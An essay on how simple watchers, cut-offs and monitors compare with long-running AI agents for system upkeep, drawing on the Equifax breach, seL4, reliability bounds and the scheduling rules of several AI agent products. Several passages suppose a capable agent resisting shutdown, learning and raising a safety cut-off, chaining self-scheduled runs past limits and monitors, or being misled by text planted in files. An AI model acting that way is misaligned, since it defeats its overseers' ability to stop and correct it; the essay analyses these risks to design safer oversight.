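*Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a breach at Equifax that went unnoticed while a monitoring device wasn't working properly. Attackers got in through a known flaw in the software behind a website where people could dispute their credit reports. From 13 May 2017, they ran about 9,000 database queries and removed the results in small amounts over encrypted connections. The device should have checked this traffic for signs of attack, but it couldn't inspect encrypted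 traffic because a digital certificate had expired. The attack lasted about 76 days and affected 148 million people. On 29 July, a network administrator doing routine checks found and replaced the expired certificate, and recognised signs of an intrusion once inspection resumed.

At Equifax, detecting intruders, the hardest of the three upkeep jobs, depended on renewing a certificate, the easiest. Visitors may complain when a public website's certificate expires, but the expiry of this one interrupted nothing that customers or staff would have noticed.

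If the device had blocked encrypted traffic instead, the website would probably have stopped working when the certificate expired, and someone would have had to fix it. But that safer default causes more outages. Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). A company that manages its certificates this badly would be tempted to turn that default off.

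Official accounts differ on how long the device was blind. GAO says the certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which settled with Equifax, also gives 10 months but refers to more than one certificate. The House Oversight Committee says Equifax failed to renew an expired certificate for 19 months.

Part of the gap may come from different end points. Ten months before the thefts began in May 2017 is July 2016, so the certificate would have been out of date for more than 12 months when the administrator replaced it. That still leaves over six months unexplained. The accounts may refer to different certificates, since so many had expired. The committee's figure perhaps deserves more weight, because its staff reviewed over 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed former employees, while GAO relied largely on what Equifax officials told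 it. On either figure, the device could not inspect encrypted traffic throughout the attack.

Equifax had another chance to find the flaw before the thefts began, when it scanned its network a week after the flaw became public. The automated scan missed the flaw on the website that the attackers used because, according to the FTC, it wasn't properly configured to check everywhere the vulnerable software might be. A scan that doesn't check the vulnerable software gives the same clean result as a scan of a safe network.

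A person doing routine checks eventually discovered the failure. People are useful as the last watcher because they can notice things that nobody wrote a test for. But the certificate had been out of date for at least ten months, so either the earlier checks hadn't covered it or nobody had carried them out. In the λT/2 formula, T is the time between checks that would have found the failure.

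## Is a simple watcher a safety gain?

Using the simplest watcher that can do the job might improve safety in two ways. It might be more reliable, and so less prone to silent failures like those in Ohio and at Equifax, because engineers can check a simple part more thoroughly than a complicated one. It might also remove the need for a capable AI system that runs for years with one goal. An arrangement can have either benefit without the other.

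### Small enough to check

Computer security researchers have argued for small parts since the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call for "economy of mechanism", which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. They thought this especially important for protection mechanisms, because normal use doesn't reveal mistakes in them. An owner who opens a lock with the right key won't find out that it also opens with a hairpin. Finding such mistakes requires reading the code line by line and examining the hardware, which is feasible only if there isn't much of either.

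A watcher with a mistake in its trigger condition can behave correctly for years, because on most days the correct output is "don't start". If the watcher is a ten-line script, its owner can read it or even test every input. For example, a disk watcher that reads whole percentages has only 101 possible readings, which a test can cover in under a second. Nobody can test every possible input to a language model that reads login records.

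Larger programs can be verified by mathematical proof. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the core of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that its C code always behaves as a precise specification requires, assuming that the compiler, the start-up code, 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware work correctly. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the verified part at 7,500. Writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into work specific to seL4 and the rest into general tools.

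Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before the main proof work on it began, and the proof work found 144 more. Most of those 144 were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that nobody had updated, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. Together, the 160 defects come to almost two per hundred lines. Even a short script can contain a defect. At the same rate, a ten-line script would have roughly a one in six chance of containing one before anyone checked it.

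Proofs also suit programs that rarely change. One new feature altered less than 5% of seL4's code, but re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year because the feature broke assumptions throughout the proof. If the owners of a network watcher revised its rules every month, they would repeatedly invalidate its proof.

AI is making proofs much easier to produce. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a system that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a 6,657-line teaching kernel that wasn't designed for verification. The work took 102 days, produced 1.6 million lines of proof and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. A program checked the proof, so nobody had to read it, but people still had to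 make sure that the theorem was the one they wanted.

The size of the code may therefore matter less in future, as long as people can still read and judge the statement being proved about it. For the disk, that statement could be "if a check finds usage above 85%, a responder starts within a minute", but nobody knows how to define "an intruder is in the network" that precisely.

The watcher also needs the right kind of proof, one showing that it acts in time whenever the trigger condition holds. The xv6 theorem limits what the system may output but doesn't require it to output anything. A watcher that failed silently, never starting a responder, would satisfy a theorem of that kind. Klein and colleagues came closer to what a watcher needs by proving that every request to the seL4 kernel finishes, so the kernel can't get stuck in an endless loop. But even a complete proof of a ten-line watcher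 doesn't cover the sensor, the clock or the underlying operating system, which may have millions of lines.

### What a timer can't do

The AI-specific argument for using a timer as the watcher is that a timer has no way to resist being switched off. It only counts and compares, and it has no goal, plans or model of its own shutdown. This argument doesn't depend on how often the watcher fails.

A timer can't fake good behavior during a test, and no message hidden in its input can persuade it to ignore an intruder. Anyone who reads its few lines of code can confirm this. But developers have to infer a capable model's behavior from its training and tests, and it may behave differently in situations they didn't test.

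However, a timer with no goals also won't stop when the actions it triggers do harm. Suppose a faulty responder deletes a few useful files each time it runs. A timer set to five minutes will start it 288 times a day. A lasting agent might notice after the second run that the files were needed. In the split system, the designer has to foresee the problem, add a rule such as "stop after three failed runs and call a person", and define what counts as a failed run.

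A timer can also be hard to get rid of, even though it does nothing to prevent its removal. If nobody remembers what a nightly job is for, staff may leave it running for fear of breaking something. This management problem is much milder than an AI system working against its administrators.

The timer is harmless, but the responder it starts can still do damage in ten minutes, and using a timer to start it doesn't make it more careful.

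### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture, named by the computer scientist Lui Sha, is a well-tested way to let a simple part protect a system from a complex one. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or change items. If it finishes on time, a simple check confirms in one pass that the list is in order. If the list is out of order or the fast program is late, the slow program does the job, so the output is always correct even when the fast program is faulty.

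The result of a control command is harder to check, because nobody may know which command is right. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A checking part predicts the state to which the command would lead.
3. If the simple controller could recover from that state, the command goes ahead.
4. If it couldn't, the checking part rejects the command and the simple controller can take over.

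In the earlier control example, x' = x + u, suppose the input u must stay between −2 and 2. If x is positive and below 2, an input of −2 brings it down. Above 2, x grows whatever the simple controller does. The complex controller can therefore do anything that keeps x below 2. But if the checking part runs only every 15 minutes, a faulty complex controller could push x up at full strength between checks, taking it from 1.11 to almost 2. The simple controller therefore has to take over at about 1.1. With checks every two minutes, it could wait until about 1.86.

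Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the plane within conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha sets three requirements for such designs: faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work despite every fault the designers have allowed for.

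In slides that share the title of Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo stresses that reliability depends on a simple core that can perform the critical functions. The 747 control laws, for example, can fly the plane. A clock that starts an AI responder is simple, but it can't renew a certificate or clear a disk, so the basic split lacks the kind of simple core that makes Simplex work.

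### When two small chances multiply

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out how much a simple backup can improve reliability. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and assessors required it to fail on no more than one in a thousand occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

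Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary systems, or "channels", gives the wrong rate for both failing together. Suppose 2% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on half of those and on none of the rest. Each channel then fails on 1% of all demands, so if their failures were unrelated, both would fail on 0.01%. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard demands, or 0.5% of the total, which is 50 times as many.

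Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple channel, B. They don't ask how often B fails but how likely it is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail. They call this pnp(B), the probability that B is not perfect. For the complex channel, A, they use pfd(A), its probability of failure on demand. The argument goes like this:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so the system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
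2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B either has a fault or it doesn't, and this is the same for every demand. If pfd(A) is already known, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the chance that A fails on this particular demand.
4. The two chances can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pfd(A) × pnp(B)

If both numbers are 0.01, the bound is 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 demands. This is an average over the systems the same engineers might have built. In the worst case, 99 of 100 such systems never fail, and the other fails as often as A would alone.

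The bound assumes that either channel alone can make the system safe, that the channels share almost no machinery, and that "perfect" refers to the right safety properties. It also leaves out hardware breakdowns, which engineers can account for separately.

### What assessors don't know

Nobody knows pfd(A) and pnp(B) exactly, and doubts about one may affect the other. If A fails a test, assessors may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would count against B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, the probability of a problem common to both channels:

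P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pfd(A) × pnp(B)

With C at 0.00001, pfd(A) at 0.001 and pnp(B) at 0.01, the bound is about 0.00002. Improving both channels to 0.0001 would reduce the product to one in a hundred million, but C would keep the total slightly above 0.00001. Claiming a C below 0.00001 would go against a recommended limit for UK civil nuclear systems.

Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a method that doesn't need C, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% confident that pfd(A) is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pnp(B) is below 0.0001 can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 0.00000001. The remaining 15% doubt still matters because it may include the possibility that the system always fails.

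Another difficulty is that tests can't easily show that something is perfect. A long run without failures might mean that B has no faults or that it has one that rarely matters. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure probability no greater than some tiny number ε. If pnqp(B) is the chance that B falls short of this, the bound becomes

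P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε × (1 − pnqp(B)) + pfd(A) × pnqp(B)

With ε at 0.000001 and the other two numbers at 0.01, this gives 0.000101, hardly more than before. The advantage is that tests can now raise confidence. In one illustrative example, the assessor starts fairly sure that B has at least a 90% chance of being perfect. The upper limit on pnqp(B) falls from 10% after one successful test to 4.7% after a thousand and about one in a million after ten million. A disk rule can go through ten million realistic tests in an afternoon, which few nuclear systems will ever do.

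### Why a watcher and a responder add instead

In the basic split, the watcher isn't a backup for the responder. When the disk fills up, the watcher has to start the responder, and the responder then has to clear the disk. Engineers call this a series arrangement, because a failure at either step leaves the disk full. Let w be the chance that the watcher fails to start a responder when one is due, and r the chance that a responder fails once started. Then

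P(upkeep fails on a demand) = w + (1 − w) × r

If w is 0.00001 and r is 0.01, the result is 0.01001, or about one failure in a hundred demands. A perfect watcher would reduce that only to 0.01.

A lasting agent that overlooks one problem in a thousand and botches one repair in a hundred fails to fix about 1.1% of problems. If a simple watcher that almost never misses a problem takes over detection, the failure rate falls only to 1.0%, because most of the failures were in the repairs. On a network, the split could easily raise the failure rate, since a simple watcher may miss far more than one intrusion in a thousand.

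Retrying at the next check helps somewhat. If the failures were unrelated, two attempts would reduce r from 0.01 to 0.0001. But the second responder is usually the same model with the same instructions, so cases that were hard for the first will probably be hard for it too. If half of the failures come from cases that defeat every attempt, retries cannot bring r below 0.005.

### Giving the simple part a brake

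The product bound applies again if a simple part can reach a safe state without the responder. Suppose a watcher starts an AI responder when the disk is 85% full, and a separate cut-off pauses all non-essential programs at 97%. The cut-off can't select which files to delete, but it leaves the last 3% for programs that must keep writing. The disk fills up only if the watcher or responder fails and the cut-off also has a fault. If the chance that the cut-off has a fault is 0.01, the bound is 0.01001 × 0.01, or about 0.0001.

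This works only if the cut-off is separate from the watcher. If one program does both jobs and has a 0.00001 chance of failing on a demand, its failure removes both protections, and the bound rises to about 0.00011. That is tolerable, but if the shared program failed on one demand in a hundred, the system would fail at least that often. The watcher's reliability therefore matters much more when the safe state also depends on the watcher.

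Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, suggests a further improvement. Non-essential programs could need a five-minute lease to write to the disk, and the watcher would renew it only while the disk is less than 97% full. If the watcher crashes, those programs stop and people notice.

Some upkeep has no safe state of this kind. Taking a website offline turns visitors away, just as an expired certificate does. For a network, the safe state might be to cut the connection to the internet. Any simple switch can do that, but it also needs a rule for when to do it. A fixed rule for recognising intruders will miss some of them, so it is certainly imperfect. That makes pnp(B) 1 and the bound just pfd(A), so the simple part adds no provable safety.

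### Failing to act and acting needlessly

Many systems, such as a plane in flight, can't stop safely. Littlewood and Rushby's paper also covers monitored systems, in which a complex channel does all the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm if the channel violates a safety rule. A larger system then has to respond, for instance by switching to another computer.

A monitored system fails by omission when the complex channel breaks a rule and the monitor misses it. The rate of such failures is at most the rate at which the complex channel breaks rules, multiplied by the chance that the monitor is imperfect. If an AI agent that manages servers breaks a rule once every 1,000 hours and the monitor has a 0.001 chance of being imperfect, violations go undetected at most once in a million hours, or about 114 years. Faults in anything the agent and monitor share add to this rate. If both rely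 on a log that hides a violation once every 10,000 hours, the rate is about a hundred times higher.

The monitor can also fail by commission, which means raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The quality of the complex channel offers no protection against this, because the monitor causes such failures by itself. Littlewood and Rushby weigh the two kinds of failure by their costs:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F(A) × P(B₁)) + c₂ × (M₂ + F(B₂) × P(B₂))

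Here c₁ is the harm from a missed violation and c₂ the harm from a needless alarm. F(A) is the rate at which the complex channel breaks rules. P(B₁) is the chance that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss violations, and P(B₂) the chance that it has one that makes it raise needless alarms. F(B₂) is the rate of needless alarms from a monitor with the second kind of fault, and M₁ and M₂ cover failures from shared parts. A P(B₁) of 0.001 already greatly reduces the risk of missed violations. If needless alarms are dangerous, P(B₂) may have to be as low as 0.000001, unless tests show that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise one.

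The same applies to triggers. A false alarm does little harm if it only starts a responder that checks the system and stops, but it could lead to deaths if it sets off a rule that disconnects a hospital's network.

### Perfect at the wrong job

A part can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause harm. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument screens went blank. Littlewood and Rushby explain that a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The plane really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the screens.

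The opposite happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer that moved the fuel was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A simpler, independent device checked for low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

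They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have shown the problem much earlier. They also observe that software requirements usually describe tasks to perform, while a monitor should check properties to maintain. That is a good argument for having the watcher do more than start tasks, because a responder can complete every task it gets while the condition people care about still fails.

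The same objection applies to mathematical proofs. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic could say their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third the size of the code when both are written in the same notation, uses simpler concepts, and is easier to reason about. I find this convincing for a kernel or a disk rule, but much less so for "a hundred failed passwords in a minute means an intruder". The doubt there is whether the rule fits the world, and the rule's brevity doesn't help with that.

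Littlewood and Rushby therefore don't apply "perfection" to the match between a rule and the event it is meant to detect. A rule may match the event well in some cases and badly in others, so it should have a failure rate like any other unreliable part. If the rule misses 12% of intrusions, then w is at least 0.12, even if the program that applies it is perfect.

### Every part works and something still goes wrong

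Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, would object to asking whether a watcher is safe on its own. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), she writes that "safety is a system property, not a component property". In her view, accidents often come from interactions between parts, and making each part more reliable won't prevent those accidents.

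Split upkeep creates many opportunities for this. Suppose a disk watcher correctly detects that space is low, and its responder correctly deletes old logs that another responder needs to investigate a possible intrusion. The evidence is lost even though no part failed. One lasting agent with both jobs might have noticed the conflict, as the Mars rover's program did when it suspended an experiment to recharge. With 20 independent triggers, there are 190 pairs of tasks that might interfere, and someone who reads each trigger separately won't see any of these conflicts.

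The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much harm a simple trigger can do when the rest of the system gives it too much power. Lala (2019) explains that the plane's MCAS software activated when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air reached a threshold. It then moved part of the tail at 0.27 degrees a second for 9.3 seconds to push the nose down. The angle reading was a single point of failure. Wrong readings set the software off repeatedly on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

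Defenders of simple watchers can reply that Leveson's argument supports simplicity in the system as a whole. Her Nautilus Institute paper, *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war*, says that simple mechanical devices give very high assurance against the accidental detonation of nuclear bombs, and that designers of those safeguards have avoided software. *Beyond Normal Accidents* lists reducing unnecessary complexity, decoupling, monitoring and interlocks among the most effective approaches to safety. An interlock is a device that prevents one action while another would make it dangerous. A one-line interlock that blocks deletion while an investigation is open could protect the logs.

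I think the reply works, but it requires the designer to show what all the watchers and responders together can do to the system, rather than just point to a ten-line watcher. That analysis may be harder for 20 simple triggers than for one complicated program.

### Rules that an intruder can learn

A fixed rule behaves the same way every time, which makes it easy to test but also easy to evade. If an alarm goes off at a hundred failed passwords a minute, an intruder can try 99 a minute, or 142,560 a day, without triggering it. A capable watcher might notice after an hour that something was wrong.

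The product bound also changes if someone chooses the demands. pfd(A) applies to demands that arise by chance, but an intruder looks for demands on which A fails. In the worst case, A fails every time, so pfd(A) becomes 1 and the bound rises from 0.0001 to pnp(B), which is 0.01. This bound is still useful because a perfect B has no weakness to find. Quasi-perfection offers less protection here, because an intruder may be able to produce at will a failing demand that would arise by chance only once in a million.

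Defenders can make simple watchers less predictable without making them much more complicated. Suppose an intruder needs ten minutes to copy files, and a clock triggers a thorough check every 15 minutes. An intruder who knows the timetable can start right after a check and finish before the next one. If the intervals are random with an average of 15 minutes, and an intruder can't predict the next check from the time since the last one, there is a 49% chance of a check during the copying, whenever it starts. Defenders can also watch for activity that intruders can't easily avoid, such as large amounts of data leaving the network.

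An intruder can mislead a more capable watcher, such as a language model, by planting text in a file name or an email, and nobody can list in advance all the texts that would work. But defenders know exactly what a simple rule misses, so they can cover the gap with something else. This is a reason to use both kinds of watcher on a network.

### Fewer failures or no lasting agent

The table compares four ways to look after the disk, using the figures given so far, to separate the two benefits. The lasting agent overlooks one problem in a thousand, the simple watcher fails on one demand in 100,000, and the agent and the responders each botch one repair in a hundred. The cut-off is separate and has a 0.01 chance of being imperfect.

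| Arrangement | Failures per million demands | Does a capable agent run all the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting agent | About 11,000 | Yes |
| Lasting agent with a cut-off | At most 110 | Yes |
| Simple watcher and responders | About 10,000 | No |
| Simple watcher, responders and a cut-off | At most 100 | No |

The cut-off accounts for nearly all the improvement in reliability, and it works about as well with a lasting agent as with the split. Replacing the agent with a simple watcher and responders hardly changes the failure rate, but it removes the capable system with a lasting goal. Even a clock that often broke down would achieve this, whereas using a capable model as the watcher would leave such a system in place, however reliable the model was.

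People who worry mainly about ordinary failures, such as full disks and expired certificates, should work on a good cut-off for the watcher and better responders. Separating the watcher from the responders may not reduce those failures at all, but anyone worried that a capable agent might protect itself from shutdown still has a reason to prefer it.

The two benefits are partly linked. The figure of 110 in the table depends on the agent not working against the cut-off. A capable agent that runs for years might learn the cut-off's limit and find a way to raise it, which would violate Sha's requirement that the complex part can't corrupt the simple one. A responder that runs for ten minutes and keeps no memory has much less opportunity to do this.

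How much the split reduces that opportunity depends on the job. If clearing the disk takes 20 minutes once a week, a capable system is running 0.2% of the time. In the earlier network example, about seven responders are running at any moment, so a capable system is always on. The watcher's simplicity then adds very little safety, and almost all of the gain comes from the limits on each responder and the separation between them.

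## What happens when the tasks set their own triggers?

A time limit on each task does little if a task can start the next one. Suppose a responder has ten minutes to look for intruders, and one of its tools lets it schedule tasks. Before its time runs out, it schedules another run for an hour later and leaves a note about three accounts that looked odd. The next run reads the note, continues the investigation and schedules a third. Every run stays within ten minutes, but the runs can continue indefinitely, and the notes let later runs pursue a plan that an earlier one began.

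In self-scheduling, a responder creates or changes the triggers that start later tasks. The watcher is still a clock that can't plan, but it now starts tasks that responders have planned.

### How long a chain of tasks lasts

Self-scheduling has good uses. The responder that renews a certificate is the first to receive the new expiry date, and one that finds a disk filling quickly may sensibly request another check in an hour instead of tomorrow. Self-triggered controllers also set the time of their next update, but they use a formula their designers fixed, whereas an AI responder uses its own judgement.

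How long the activity lasts depends on m, the average number of later runs each run schedules. If m is below 1, the activity dies out, and one run leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) runs, counting itself: ten if m is 0.9 and a hundred if m is 0.99. If every run schedules exactly one successor, the chain never ends. If every run schedules two, each for an hour after it starts, then starting from one run there are 1,024 runs in the eleventh hour.

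An instruction such as "if you aren't sure, check again later" produces an endless chain of tasks if the responder is never sure, even if nobody intended one.

### Twelve million tokens a day

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system of the same name that keeps one AI agent running for weeks with a permanent memory. The agent can schedule its own work by creating and changing jobs, including work sessions, follow-up reminders and recurring research. At the start of each cycle of taking in input and acting on it, the program gives the agent a summary that includes pending and overdue jobs.

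By default, Springdrift allows up to 20 self-started cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour. Once the agent reaches either limit, the scheduler skips further jobs until the hourly window rolls over. These limits still allow 480 cycles and 12 million tokens a day for as long as the program runs.

The caps would stop the doubling chain from growing, but they wouldn't end it. The chain would reach 16 runs in the fifth hour, and 32 would be due in the sixth, of which the scheduler would allow 20. It would then continue at 20 runs an hour, and useful work that came due after the twentieth run, such as a certificate renewal, would have to wait or be missed. A slower chain of one run an hour would never reach the caps, because it would use only 5% of the permitted cycles, and it could go on just as long.

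Springdrift also has a monitor that looks for patterns such as too many cycles in a short time. It can force a pause or alert the operator, but a slow chain gives it little to detect.

Reliability makes this more important. During a 23-day trial with one operator, Springdrift recovered from 714 language-model timeouts and several crashes without help. A watcher should be able to recover from such failures, but the same ability would keep an unwanted chain of tasks going.

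### Who may write a trigger

Makers of AI agents handle tasks that set their own triggers in different ways. According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, scheduled runs of its Hermes Agent can't create, edit or remove jobs by default, to prevent runaway scheduling loops. The user can lift this restriction with one setting, which lets a scheduled run schedule follow-up tasks, change how often it runs, or act as a "librarian" that reorganises the whole list of jobs. All jobs stay in a single list that the user can edit, and Nous Research recommends instructions that update existing jobs rather than create new ones on every run.

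Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has one scheduler that normally starts each run in a new session and another that doesn't. The first runs cloud scheduled tasks, formerly called routines. A user saves a prompt and attaches triggers, which can be schedules, messages from other programs or events on the code-sharing site GitHub. A schedule can start a task at most once an hour. The command that creates scheduled tasks doesn't work inside these sessions, so a run can't use it to schedule another run.

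A task may still start another run indirectly. Suppose one task proposes changes to a program, and a second task starts whenever someone proposes a change. The first task can then trigger the second without changing a schedule. If the second task's comments trigger the first, the two can keep triggering each other. Anthropic limits how many GitHub events can start runs each hour and drops the rest, which again limits how often runs start but not how long the cycle continues.

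The second scheduler works inside an open Claude Code session, where the conversation carries over from one run to the next. If the user gives no interval, Claude decides after each round how long to wait, between one minute and one hour, and prints its reason. Anthropic makes recurring tasks and these loops expire seven days after they are created, to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. A loop that runs every minute can still run about 10,000 times in that period. But unlike an hourly cap, the expiry ends the activity unless someone or something creates the task again.

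If a round ends without booking the next one or stopping the loop, this scheduler books one extra wake-up about 20 minutes later. If that round also does neither, the loop ends.

ChatGPT users can create scheduled tasks on a form or by asking in a conversation. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists limits from 3 active tasks on the free plan to 15 on the Pro and Enterprise plans. Tasks that respond to events, such as a new email, can run 30 times an hour and 720 times a day in total, so the daily limit allows the hourly maximum all day. Monitoring tasks can use what earlier runs found and stop when they meet a stated end condition.

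Users don't always choose the trigger. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly update task that the user never requested. The user can pause or delete it, but only after noticing it.

### How OpenClaw's heartbeat became an ordinary job

OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messages, files and other tools, has changed its approach during 2026. In February it had scheduled jobs and a separate "heartbeat", which woke the agent every 30 minutes by default and prompted it to follow a checklist. The agent could edit that checklist and its other instructions, so it could change what its future runs did by changing one file.

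A later version ran the heartbeat on the same scheduler as other jobs, although OpenClaw still treated it as a special system-owned monitor. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes the next step, which turned heartbeats into ordinary jobs. Each has its own schedule, instructions, run history and private notes. The owner can edit, disable or delete it, and restarts won't bring a deleted one back. The scheduler no longer reads the old checklist file, and listing tasks in a job's notes doesn't schedule them.

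This makes the watcher easier to find and remove, but the recurring activity continues. Setting up OpenClaw still creates a "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation. Each run can also rewrite its own job's notes, but this doesn't give it access to other jobs.

According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the scheduler is part of the Gateway (the program that manages the agent's connections), not the model. If a user keeps asking for the same work, the agent may offer to schedule it, but must state the proposed time and task in plain words and wait for the user to agree. It then runs the job once as a test and deletes it if the test fails.

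OpenClaw also limits what later runs can do to their triggers. Some separate runs can see and delete only their own job. A run can also propose the time of its next check, which OpenClaw adjusts to fit the job's limits. With a minimum wait of 15 minutes and a maximum of four hours, the job runs between about 6 and 96 times a day, whatever the model proposes. Only authenticated owners and administrators can manage all jobs, and they can ask the agent to make changes for them. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, the permissions for these requests work once and expire after 60 seconds.

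The table compares the main arrangements.

| System | What keeps watch | Who can write triggers | What carries over between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud tasks | Anthropic's cloud scheduler | The user | Changed files and sent messages, but normally not the conversation |
| Claude Code session tasks | The open session | The user and Claude | The conversation |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT's scheduler | The user, and OpenAI for some finance updates | Earlier findings, in monitoring tasks |
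| OpenClaw | The Gateway | Owners, often through the agent; some jobs can adjust their next check | Private notes, and the conversation in some jobs |
| Hermes Agent | A scheduler that checks every minute | The user, and scheduled runs if the user allows it | Mostly files and saved results, since each run starts a new session |
| Springdrift | A scheduler inside the program | The operator and the agent | Permanent memory |

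### Letting models choose when to wake

Documentation describes what agents may do, but not how well they choose when to act. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying real news, market prices and social media posts on a simulated clock. Its tasks lasted from two weeks to two months of simulated time, whereas SentinelBench tested waits of minutes. Eight language models had to decide when to act, with a limited budget for model calls. Most were cheaper models, because more capable ones would have used up the budget.

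Each model tried three ways of waking:

- With the sleep tool, the agent chose how long to wait and then continued.
- With the watcher tool, it wrote a Python program that could wait, check for news or prices, and return control to the agent when something matched. The program could also do some of the work itself.
- With scheduled jobs, a fixed timetable started short runs. The agent could add triggers of its own and edit or delete those, but it couldn't change the timetable.

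The table averages the scores of all eight models. Most scores run from 0 to 100. For the forecasting task, 100 is perfect, 0 is what an agent would get by always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" answers, and a negative score means it did worse than that.

| Task | Sleep | Watcher program | Scheduled jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn before a price jumps on a prediction market | 10 | 9 | 12 |
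| Keep forecasts on 60 questions up to date | −7 | −3 | −20 |
| Notice when events have settled a question | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Recommend new posts that will become popular | 33 | 34 | 27 |
| Deliver a digest every day | 92 | 92 | 99 |
| Report three market prices every hour | 68 | 88 | 85 |
| Enter company filings in a web form | 28 | 50 | 55 |
| Keep a trading account in order through a website | 54 | 47 | 63 |

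Scheduled jobs did best on the digest and the two website tasks, the tasks most like ordinary upkeep. But people had written the basic timetable and the agents couldn't remove it, so these results support human-written triggers more than self-scheduling. In one published record of a week with scheduled jobs, GPT-5.6 luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, never added a trigger of its own.

Waking more often can also do harm. In the forecasting task, agents with scheduled jobs woke most often and kept moving their estimates towards 0% or 100%, which made many wrong forecasts overconfident.

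Watcher programs worked well when the job was easy to code. With them, three of the eight models scored a perfect 100 on the hourly price check. GPT-5.6 terra's perfect runs cost an average of $0.23, because the program could fetch the prices and send the reports itself, with almost no use of a language model. But a faulty program can repeat its mistake every hour. GPT-5.6 luna's watcher runs cost an average of $0.01 but scored only 74 on average, compared with 99 for scheduled jobs at $6.96.

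Choosing a wake time freely also had an advantage over a fixed timetable. In one run, GPT-5.6 terra forecast that an American employment report would move a prediction market about interest rates. It slept until 13:40 and issued a correct warning one minute before the price fell. But the two GPT models made six runs with each way of waking, and they anticipated the report in only one run with the sleep tool, three with watcher programs and none with scheduled jobs.

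### A sleep of three weeks

The most serious scheduling failure came in the daily digest. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 delivered its digests normally for a week and then slept for three weeks. On the last day it tried to deliver all the missed digests at once, although its instructions required one a day. The timer worked correctly throughout. Self-triggered controllers have the same problem, since one bad choice of waiting time removes every later chance to correct it.

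On this task, Haiku averaged 42 with the sleep tool, 82 with watcher programs and 96 with scheduled jobs. With a maximum wait of one day, the long sleep would have caused only one missed digest.

In the popularity task, agents with the sleep tool often picked an interval at the start and kept it, so a poor early choice could also last. Qwen3.7-plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 5.5 in a run where it woke every 12 hours, compared with 38 in runs where it woke every six. In another run, Qwen woke on schedule but did nothing each time, which would look healthy to the watcher.

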